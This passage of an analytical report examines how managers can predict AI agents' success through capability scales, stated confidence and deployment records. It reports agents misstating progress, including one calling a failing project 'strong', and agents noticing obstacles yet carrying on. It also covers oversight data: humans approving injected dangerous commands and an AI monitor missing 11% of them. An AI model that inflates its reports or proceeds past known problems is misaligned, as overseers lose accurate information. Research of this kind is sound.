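| Small language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
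| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The system's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score is the same for every item, so it does no better than a coin toss at predicting which items a system will get right. Word embeddings are nearly as good as the other predictors on familiar tasks but useless on new benchmarks. They probably capture which test a question comes from, which helps only while the tests stay the same.

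The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 can greatly reduce how much work a manager can release unchecked. Suppose an agent gets 80% of tasks right, and the manager wants to release as many as possible unchecked while keeping 97% of the released work correct. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the manager can release about a third of the tasks at 0.84, a quarter at 0.81 and 8% at 0.75.

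Demand levels predict success only modestly better than the small language model in the table, but their advantage in calibration is clearer. The probabilities based on demand levels differed from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The small language model's probabilities differed by about 4, 8 and 12 points.

The results were weaker for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, as today's leading models do. The 2025 version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the demand-based predictor's accuracy for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, the strongest model tested, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and the small language model reached 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of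 items hard enough to make the best models fail. If they are right, adding harder items would help, but researchers would have to keep doing so as models improve.

Both kinds of predictor work before the agent has done anything, so a firm can send a task to another system or a person without first paying for a failed attempt. Training the small language model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each system it had to predict. The demand-based predictor takes little computation to train, but another language model has to rate every new task on all 18 scales. In the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues also tried LLaMA-3.1-8B as the rater. Agreement with people's ratings fell to 0.74, and the predictions became moderately worse.

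The 0.81 for new tasks is not directly comparable with the 64% chance that the better of two interviewees is the better worker, because the predictor compares two tasks for one system, whereas the interview compares two people. The tasks also ranged from simple questions about dates to olympiad mathematics, and telling such tasks apart is easier than picking the one reconciliation in 20 that will go wrong. The researchers left out tasks with several valid answers, tasks that required long passages of text, and items on which two AI graders disagreed, so the test would have excluded much of what a manager delegates.

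### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues (August 2026) applied the approach to the workplace. They chose their own set of 18 capabilities, covering memory, control of attention and planning, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the demands of nearly 20,000 items from existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings for them barely agreed. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because items that demanded one capability in a group usually demanded the others too.

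They then profiled six AI systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. The profiles were much the same in shape, with all six systems strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, reasoning about causes and the use of objects, and keeping track of things out of sight. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from the others most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best scored 2.37. Each point on the scale multiplies the capability by about 2.7.

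The order of the strengths and weaknesses is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. The average score was 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for keeping track of hidden objects, but the systems correctly answered 59% of the items that required the first and 46% of those that required the second. The much larger gap in scores depends on how the statistical model attributes errors to different abilities when an item requires several at once. The researchers tested this model on 20 simulated systems with known profiles, and the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84 on average. But they used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the test doesn't show that real AI systems fit those assumptions.

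The profiles also describe models without tools. If an agent has a program that keeps a running list of open invoices, it doesn't need to be good at keeping track of things it can't see.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six occupational domains, from warehousing to programming. Each employee picked the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. They then designed a "robot helper" for each activity by choosing the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

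A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Its suitability scores ranged only from about 4.1 to 4.6, while those of the four weakest systems were between 1.7 and 3.4. These results would help a manager choose a system, but not decide which tasks not to give it. The scores varied so little because employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities whatever the activity, mainly planning, language and several kinds of memory.

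### Important is not the same as difficult

Even if employees had distinguished more sharply between activities, their points couldn't show whether a system is good enough for any of them, because the points show only how important each ability is relative to the others, not what level of ability an activity requires.

Suppose accountants weight the abilities needed for reconciliations by giving planning 50 points, factual knowledge 40 and reading tables 10. Agent A scores 4 on planning, 5 on knowledge and 1 on reading tables, for a weighted average of 4.1. Agent B scores 4 on all three and averages 4.0. Agent A looks slightly more suitable, but it will fail every reconciliation if they all require at least a 2 in reading tables.

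Employees are also likely to give few points to the capabilities that AI systems may lack. Few of them chose spatial reasoning or keeping track of hidden objects, and Prunty and colleagues suggest that people do these things too automatically to notice. For example, an accountant wouldn't think to list being able to see which column a number is in as a job requirement.

Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores only compare systems and don't give a probability of success. They liken the scores to an aptitude test that helps an employer shortlist candidates, who must still pass a probationary period. To predict success, someone would have to rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items. The researchers considered this impractical for whole organisations, because employees don't have the time and few firms have a suitable collection of tasks. A firm that has already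 built a test from its past reconciliations does have such a collection. A language model could rate those 60 tasks in an afternoon, and the firm could then check whether a predictor trained on public benchmarks correctly predicts success on its own work.

### When a language model rates the difficulty

Both projects use language models to rate how demanding a task is for language models, which looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the models only apply a rubric that human experts wrote, and that their ratings agree well with experts' ratings.

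The circularity does little harm to prediction, because the predictor is tested against a system's results on items the predictor hasn't seen, and biased ratings can't change those results. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the predictions were about as accurate. GPT-4o, which rated the items, was the most predictable of the 15 models, but it was also the most predictable when the small language model made the predictions without seeing the ratings. A likelier reason than GPT-4o's role as rater is that the researchers removed items on which graders disagreed about its answers, which excluded some of its borderline cases.

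The circularity is more of a problem for interpreting the ratings. A rater may overlook what makes a task hard. In the accounting test, the agent missed the lawyers' fees because it never opened a key document. A language model that reads the assignment and sees two balances of zero could easily rate the task as undemanding.

The evidence that raters agree is also weaker for workplace capabilities than for ADeLe. Prunty and colleagues report that their two raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items for every capability they kept. But most of the ratings were 1 or 2, so raters could often be within one level of each other without much understanding. No item reached level 5 on any of the eight merged scales, and few reached level 4.

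### Failures on easy tasks

The scales rate difficulty by what people can do, so they are useful only if AI systems also fail more often as the level rises. ChatGPT 3.5's success on school mathematics was unrelated to how hard people found the problems, but over a wider range of difficulty, the two are related.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that items harder for people can also be harder for AI, since the models' success fell along a logistic curve as the items got harder. The 2024 study is better known for finding that even the largest models kept making mistakes on items people find easy, so there was no level of difficulty below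 which a user could safely stop checking.

Those models are now out of date. Some benchmarks in ADeLe contain only questions with low demands. Among these, GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 98.9% right in date arithmetic but only 89% in TimeQA, a set of questions about when things happened. The researchers estimated that about 2% of answers were graded wrongly, which could explain all of GPT-4o's errors in date arithmetic but not most of its errors in TimeQA.

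Newer models can fail at an easy part of a hard task. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a web application for practising three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but they couldn't reliably complete the task, most often because they chose positions that were impossible under the rules of chess. A novice programmer would have struggled with the board but would have checked that the application could be used for practice. This is only one example, the models tested are no longer the latest, and Mineault and colleagues expected that later ones might get it right.

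They also looked for a change in the pattern of failure over time. If an AI system were equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of it. For people, the ratio is about one twenty-fifth. Mineault and colleagues take a low ratio as a sign that a worker recovers from mistakes, since success then falls more slowly on long tasks. But failures on trivial tasks also lower the ratio, as METR found with Opus 4.6, so a low ratio alone doesn't show that a system recovers well.

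### Why similar tasks can have different results

Nobody knows exactly what a large language model has learned, so it is hard to find out why it succeeds at one task and fails at a similar one. For *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore trained very small neural networks on an invented game in which the right answer is always known.

Each round of the game has a board with four weights, each in one of five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less turns a hidden switch off, a total of 24 or more turns it on, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board. When it is off, the next board has a 50% chance of a low total in slot 1 and a 25% chance of a high one. When it is on, these odds are reversed. The network receives one board after another and has to predict the odds.

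The networks learned the game almost perfectly on average, with an error less than one-thirtieth of the study's pass mark. But on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test them, their worst predictions were as wrong as if the switch had been in the opposite position.

The networks had learned only what the predictions required. A simple program could read the total in slot 1 from a network's internal values about 97% of the time, but the totals in the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time. Even for slot 1, the networks tended to misread boards close to the cutoffs. Boards with totals of 12 and 13 look nearly identical, but one turns the switch off and the other doesn't. Such cases were also rare in training, where only 2.5% of the low boards were within a point of the cutoff.

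Something similar could happen in accounting. Suppose a firm records equipment as an asset if it costs more than $5,000 and as an expense if it costs less. An agent might handle invoices for $200 and $50,000 correctly every time and still get one for $4,990 wrong. It would score very well on a test made up of ordinary invoices. A capability profile wouldn't predict the error either, because invoices for $4,990 and $200 require the same level of every ability in the profile.

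Missing information explained only part of the networks' errors, because they still misread some boards when Tsiokos gave them the exact totals. They misread at most two of the 24,435 possible boards when each possible total had its own code, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Further training could also damage what a network had already learned. A component that calculated the totals perfectly became inexact after a single update aimed at improving the predictions.

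Mineault and colleagues instead attribute jaggedness to a shortage of training data on how people think, as opposed to what they write. The two explanations are compatible, but Tsiokos's networks became uneven even with unlimited examples and a simple rule to learn. Those networks had only a few dozen units, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. If they do, a firm that changes the format of its ledger files should retest its agent, even if the contents are the same.

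### Profiling people on the same scales

Prunty and colleagues would also like to profile human workers, so that a manager could compare an accountant and an AI agent ability by ability. The rubrics describe tasks rather than whoever performs them, so in principle they apply to both.

The main obstacle is time. At a minute per item, a person would need about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, to complete the test that the six AI systems took, so people would have to take a much shorter version. *Scales++* (2025) already uses the ADeLe scales to pick small sets of items for testing AI more cheaply, but a short test leaves more uncertainty about each ability, and a profile needs estimates of many. A profile may also add little to what a single score predicts about people, because those who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. This is why employers could rely for so long on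 a single test of general mental ability.

The levels also need to mean the same thing on every scale. If a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the level below on one scale, and a third as many on another, then one person in 10,000 can reach level 4 on the first scale and one in 81 can on the second. An AI system that scored 4 on both would be exceptional on the first scale but only good on the second.

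Romero and colleagues tried to make the scales comparable by using results from school assessments such as PISA and from other tests that people have taken. Since the people who take such tests don't represent the world's population, they used a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, given the test-takers' age, schooling and other characteristics. On this basis, current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. They checked the method by predicting the results of whole samples from those of subgroups, and the best version had small errors. They had no such check for people outside the samples, who make up most of the world.

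A comparison with the world's population is also of limited use to a law firm, because the firm's accountants are not a random sample of that population. The firm would need profiles of its own staff or of accountants in general.

Even with those, an accountant and an agent with the same profile might succeed at different tasks, because they may do them in different ways. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning while AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. A rating of how much planning a program requires could then predict which people will struggle to write it but mispredict whether an AI will. They conclude that only results from deployments can show where descriptions of work based on human abilities stop applying to AI.

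## What AI systems and people say about their own limits

A manager can ask a worker whether they can do a task instead of building a profile of their abilities. An accountant might say they have never done a similar task, and an AI agent can estimate its chance of success as a percentage. These answers help only if workers are less confident about the tasks they get wrong than about those they get right.

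### How well people know their own abilities

Zell and Krizan's *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014) combined many meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance. The correlation averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 across the meta-analyses. By the formula used for interview scores, a correlation of 0.29 means that, of two people, the one with the higher self-rating performs better 59% of the time, which is close to the 60% for cognitive tests and job performance.

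People rated themselves more accurately on specific skills, and on tasks that were objective, familiar or simple. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, they judged their language skills best and their non-verbal skills worst. Zell and Krizan attribute this to feedback, because speakers soon find out when others don't understand them. A later review of 67 studies, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, found a correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and performance in language. So a manager will probably learn more by asking an accountant how well they handle foreign-currency reconciliations than by asking whether they are good at their job.

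These correlations compare people with one another. They would be the same if everyone overrated themselves by 20 points, so they don't measure overconfidence. They also don't show whether an accountant can tell which of their own tasks will go wrong.

### What a request for help is worth

A colleague's doubts can be informative even if the colleague misses most of their own errors. Suppose an accountant working alone would get 90% of reconciliations right, and asks for help with 40% of those they would get wrong and 5% of those they would get right. When the accountant asks for help, the chance that they would have made an error is 47%, compared with 10% overall. When they don't ask, the chance is still about 7%. The manager should take a request for help seriously but not be much reassured when the accountant doesn't ask.

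A question often also identifies the problem, such as a missing bill. People seldom ask for no reason, because asking takes time and may be embarrassing. Embarrassment also keeps some people from asking, which is why supervisors of junior doctors pay attention to whether a trainee asks in time.

An AI agent can report 95% confidence as easily as 70%, and the number may depend on how the question is worded. This makes its stated confidence hard to interpret without a record of how often the agent has been right.

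### Before, during and after the work

Before an AI system starts a task, a manager can ask how likely it is to succeed. The manager can ask again while it works, or ask how confident it is in the finished result. The first prediction helps the manager decide who should do the task. A revised prediction could justify stopping the system early, and its confidence in the result could determine whether anyone checks the work.

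Stated confidence can be miscalibrated, meaning too high or too low on average, or it can fail to distinguish successes from failures. Researchers measure how well it distinguishes them with the score used for the demand-level predictor, which is the chance that a success received a higher estimate than a failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly (recounted in Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). But recalling a fact takes a single step, whereas an agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task.

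### Predictions before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming problems, and warned them that a failure would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable models predicted better in the Claude family, but not in the other two. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the problem before predicting. Today's models normally reason before they answer, so they might predict differently.

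People may be no better than language models at predicting their own accuracy. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline, but they cite an experiment by Cash and others on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which the models usually did about as well as people, or better.

In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. A correct program earned $1 and a faulty one lost $1. The models could do only half the jobs, so accepting every offer would have earned nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs they could do would have earned 50 cents per offer. The models saw the results of the jobs they accepted. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

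Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious, but no better at predicting which jobs it could do. A firm could get a similar benefit by setting a stricter cutoff. All the models made roughly rational choices given their estimates, so their losses came mainly from estimates that were too high.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. The request is partly contradictory, since a model that can supply the correct answer should also be able to pick it, but none of their responses mentioned this.

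### Coding agents at each stage

Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before, during and after 100 programming tasks, which required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. The estimates came from a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work.

| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
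| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates also did little to separate good work from bad. Before the work started, the ranking scores were 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After an ordinary review of the finished work, they fell to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but surprisingly, seeing the finished work didn't improve the scores.

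Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent asked beforehand estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution needed the exact name of a browser setting that the agent could not look up. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes overcame this. For one failed change, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. But on average, the instruction lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so a manager could have achieved as much by subtracting 12 points from each estimate. The instruction seemed to help Gemini and Claude distinguish successes from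 failures, but the improvement could be due to chance.

### Doubts during a long task

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A manager would reasonably check on a human colleague who grew less confident halfway through a job, but stopping these agents when their confidence dropped would have cancelled tasks that were going to succeed as well as tasks that were going to fail.

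Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend on another set of programming tasks, where ten models estimated their chances of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The results may differ because these agents judged their own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent to judge it, or because the studies tested different models.

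Early confidence is a poor guide in research tasks too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models search for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average ranking score was no higher than 0.60. It was still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, but rose to 0.85 at the end.

The likely cause is that the agents kept changing direction. On one set of web-search questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change, with an average of 8.5. In one case, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, each combining the clues differently. The fourth led to the right person, and confidence rose to 95%. The early figures were the agent's confidence in searches it then abandoned. Li, Yu and colleagues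 got better results when they let agents finish and started again if final confidence was low than when they intervened midway.

Final confidence was much more informative in these research tasks (0.85) than in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks (0.51 to 0.58). The models and methods differed, but the kind of task may also matter. In a research task, an agent can check an answer, such as a headmaster's name, against every clue in the question. A faulty program can look complete, as the law firm's reconciliation did with its two matching zero balances.

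### Reporting a problem and acting on it

An agent may recognise an obstacle and carry on anyway. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a test with obstacles built into computer tasks. The agent identified 54 of 64 obstacles but met a strict standard for responding to them in only 26 cases. A manager who wants an agent to stop when a bill is missing therefore has to test both whether it mentions the missing bill and whether it stops. Measuring how often agents stop to ask in ordinary use requires deployment records.

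Optimistic progress reports can also be wrong. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research work, an agent reported that its project was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was meant to improve. It had made similarly optimistic predictions after changing the code or starting new runs, without first checking the results. Asking the agent for its latest score would have been more useful than asking for its opinion of the project.

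### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An AI system also expresses confidence by choosing to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields including law, business and health, and allows a model to decline to answer. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

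In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 11%, so it answers 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, or about 5% of all questions. The table shows the same calculation for two other models. The 65% for Opus follows from its guessing rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

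| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, when it gives a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |

Of the three, Opus answers the most questions correctly, but a user who can't check its answers will get a wrong one about one time in five. Opus would be the best choice if wrong answers did no harm. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon scores 49 per 100 questions, Argon 44 and Opus 31.

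Models have improved quickly on this test. When it first appeared, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon now scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. But the test covers factual recall, and a model that declines to guess a date may still go ahead with a reconciliation when it lacks a document it needs.

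### Training an agent to predict its own success

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state at every step its chance of eventually completing the task. Part of the reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This part of the reward is highest on average when the agent states the true chance. If the true chance is 30%, for example, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 90% earns 0.43.

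In a simulated environment, this training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to less than 12, without making the agent worse at the tasks. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

When Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts in three environments, its ranking scores rose to between 0.68 and 0.85. In two of the three, a simpler predictor that used only the step number and output length scored higher. The model is also tiny by current standards, so the result shows that such training can work, but not how well it would work on leading models.

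### Learning to read a misleading signal

A manager may be able to learn how often an agent is right when it reports 90% confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 200 people. They saw an AI's judgement of which colour of moving dots was the most common, along with its confidence. They had to say whether the AI was right, and then learned the answer. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence for 50 rounds.

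| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate midpoint | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident AI about as well as they learned to use one whose confidence was centred correctly. They had much more trouble learning to use a reversed signal, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the people in the reversed-signal group as non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

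Managers will find it harder to learn from most agents than the participants in this experiment did from its AI. The AI's confidence ranked right and wrong answers almost perfectly. The way the researchers generated that confidence implies a ranking score above 0.99, whereas the coding agents scored 0.51 to 0.64 before or after the work. People can learn to discount an inflated number, but practice won't help them separate successes from failures if the number is the same for both. The participants also got immediate feedback, and the AI was wrong often enough for them to learn from its errors.

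### Turning stated confidence into a checking rule

A firm with enough tasks can keep a written record instead of relying on a manager's memory. Suppose an agent states its confidence after each of 400 reconciliations, accountants thoroughly check them all, and the manager groups the results by stated confidence. At the costs used in the earlier comparison of human, checked and unchecked work, skipping the check is cheapest for groups where fewer than 2.8% of the results are wrong, and giving the task to a person is cheapest for groups where the agent gets more than about 36% wrong.

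| Stated confidence | Tasks | Errors | Error rate | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or 100% | 200 | 4 | 2% | Accept without a check |
| 95% to 98% | 120 | 12 | 10% | Check |
| 85% to 94% | 50 | 12 | 24% | Check |
| Below 85% | 30 | 15 | 50% | Have a person do it |

A manager who took the agent's numbers literally would have someone check a task the agent rated at 80%, because a 20% error rate falls between the two thresholds. But the record shows that half of these tasks go wrong, so having a person redo them from the start is cheaper. If the agent has already done the work, the money spent running it is lost, but in this example running it costs nothing.

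The rule reduces the number of checks from 400 to 170. It lowers the average cost per task only from about 50 to 44, because checks already cost little compared with the errors they prevented. The saving is this small even though the agent is fairly good at judging its own work, with a ranking score of about 0.81. If its score were close to 0.5, every row would have an error rate of around 11%, and the rule would be to check everything.

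Recalibration can hide this problem. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted the estimates GPT gave after ordinary reviews to fit the known results. This reduced the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1 but left the ranking unchanged. An agent that gives every task a 35% chance of success is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 35% of them, but its estimates are useless for deciding which ones to check.

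The error rate in the top row is also uncertain. With four errors in 200 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%, and at that rate checking would be cheaper than skipping checks. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the manager would need roughly 1,200 checked tasks in that row to be 95% sure that the true rate was below 2.8%. A cautious manager might keep checking until then, or start by skipping checks only on reconciliations where an error would be cheap to fix.

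The manager should choose the confidence bands before looking at the errors, or test the rule on new tasks, because bands picked to fit past results will look more reliable than they are. The manager should also ask the agent about its confidence in the same way every time, since asking it to look for bugs can change its stated confidence without changing the work. Accountants should still check a random sample of the top row, so that the manager notices if its error rate rises. If the firm switches models, it needs a new table, even if the new model is better at reconciliations.

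## Records from deployment

Companies that run AI systems for the public have far larger records than a firm with 400 checked reconciliations. These records cover the tasks people actually hand over and how they supervise the work, and they can include failures too rare to appear in a few hundred trials. But the tasks are not a random sample, often nobody checks the results, and the company that keeps the records usually sells the system.

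### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Until recently, it asked users to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, unless they had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

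Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Supervisors of junior doctors do something similar when they leave the room but stay within call. They decide this separately for each kind of work, whereas full automatic approval covers everything the agent does in a session.

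In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. So a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors. Anthropic suggests it could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks.

People also let the agent work for longer at a stretch. The typical turn took about 45 seconds throughout, but the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models can handle more independence than people give them.

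Some of its evidence supports this. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Turn length would also have grown smoothly if users had simply become bolder. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the new users and their different projects were part of the reason.

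### Why permission measures trust

Users' approvals don't reliably show how accurate an agent is, because users approve nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate could be sensible. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

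If ordinary users were no more attentive than these testers, requiring approval would barely reduce the share of commands that are dangerous. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Users approve 97% of all commands and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, so about one in 1,120 approved commands would be dangerous. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files are at risk.

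Anthropic ran the study to support a replacement for these requests, called auto mode, in which a separate AI check reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands but, as Willison points out, would have let through the other 11%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

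Permission can also grow because the mix of users changes. People who find an agent unreliable tend to stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are mostly people for whom it worked. Their greater trust may be justified for their own tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do for the people who left.

Deployment records also depend on default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. This will have raised the share of sessions in which nobody approves each step, even if no user's opinion of the agent changed. Similarly, a law firm's records will show fewer corrections every month whether the agent is improving or the firm's accountants have stopped opening the agent's reconciliations.

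### How often the agent stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of the stops by reason:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
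| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

This is evidence against the strong claim, in Bara's framework for teams of people and AI, that an agent cannot recognise when a task is underspecified, since Claude Code does so at least sometimes. But the table includes only the cases where it asked. Managers worry more about the vague requests it carried out without asking, and nobody counted those.

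A firm can count missed gaps and needless questions by running its own test, in which some requests lack a necessary fact. If an agent asks for more information on 30 of 40 incomplete requests and 5 of 100 complete ones, it has missed 10 gaps and asked needlessly 5 times. A deployment record gives only the total number of questions. An agent that asks at random could produce the same total, although it probably wouldn't ask more often on complex tasks. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

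### The same agent in different hands

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares how well the agent works for different people. It covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based more on knowledge of the subject than on programming skill. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce, and who notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

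A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passed tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
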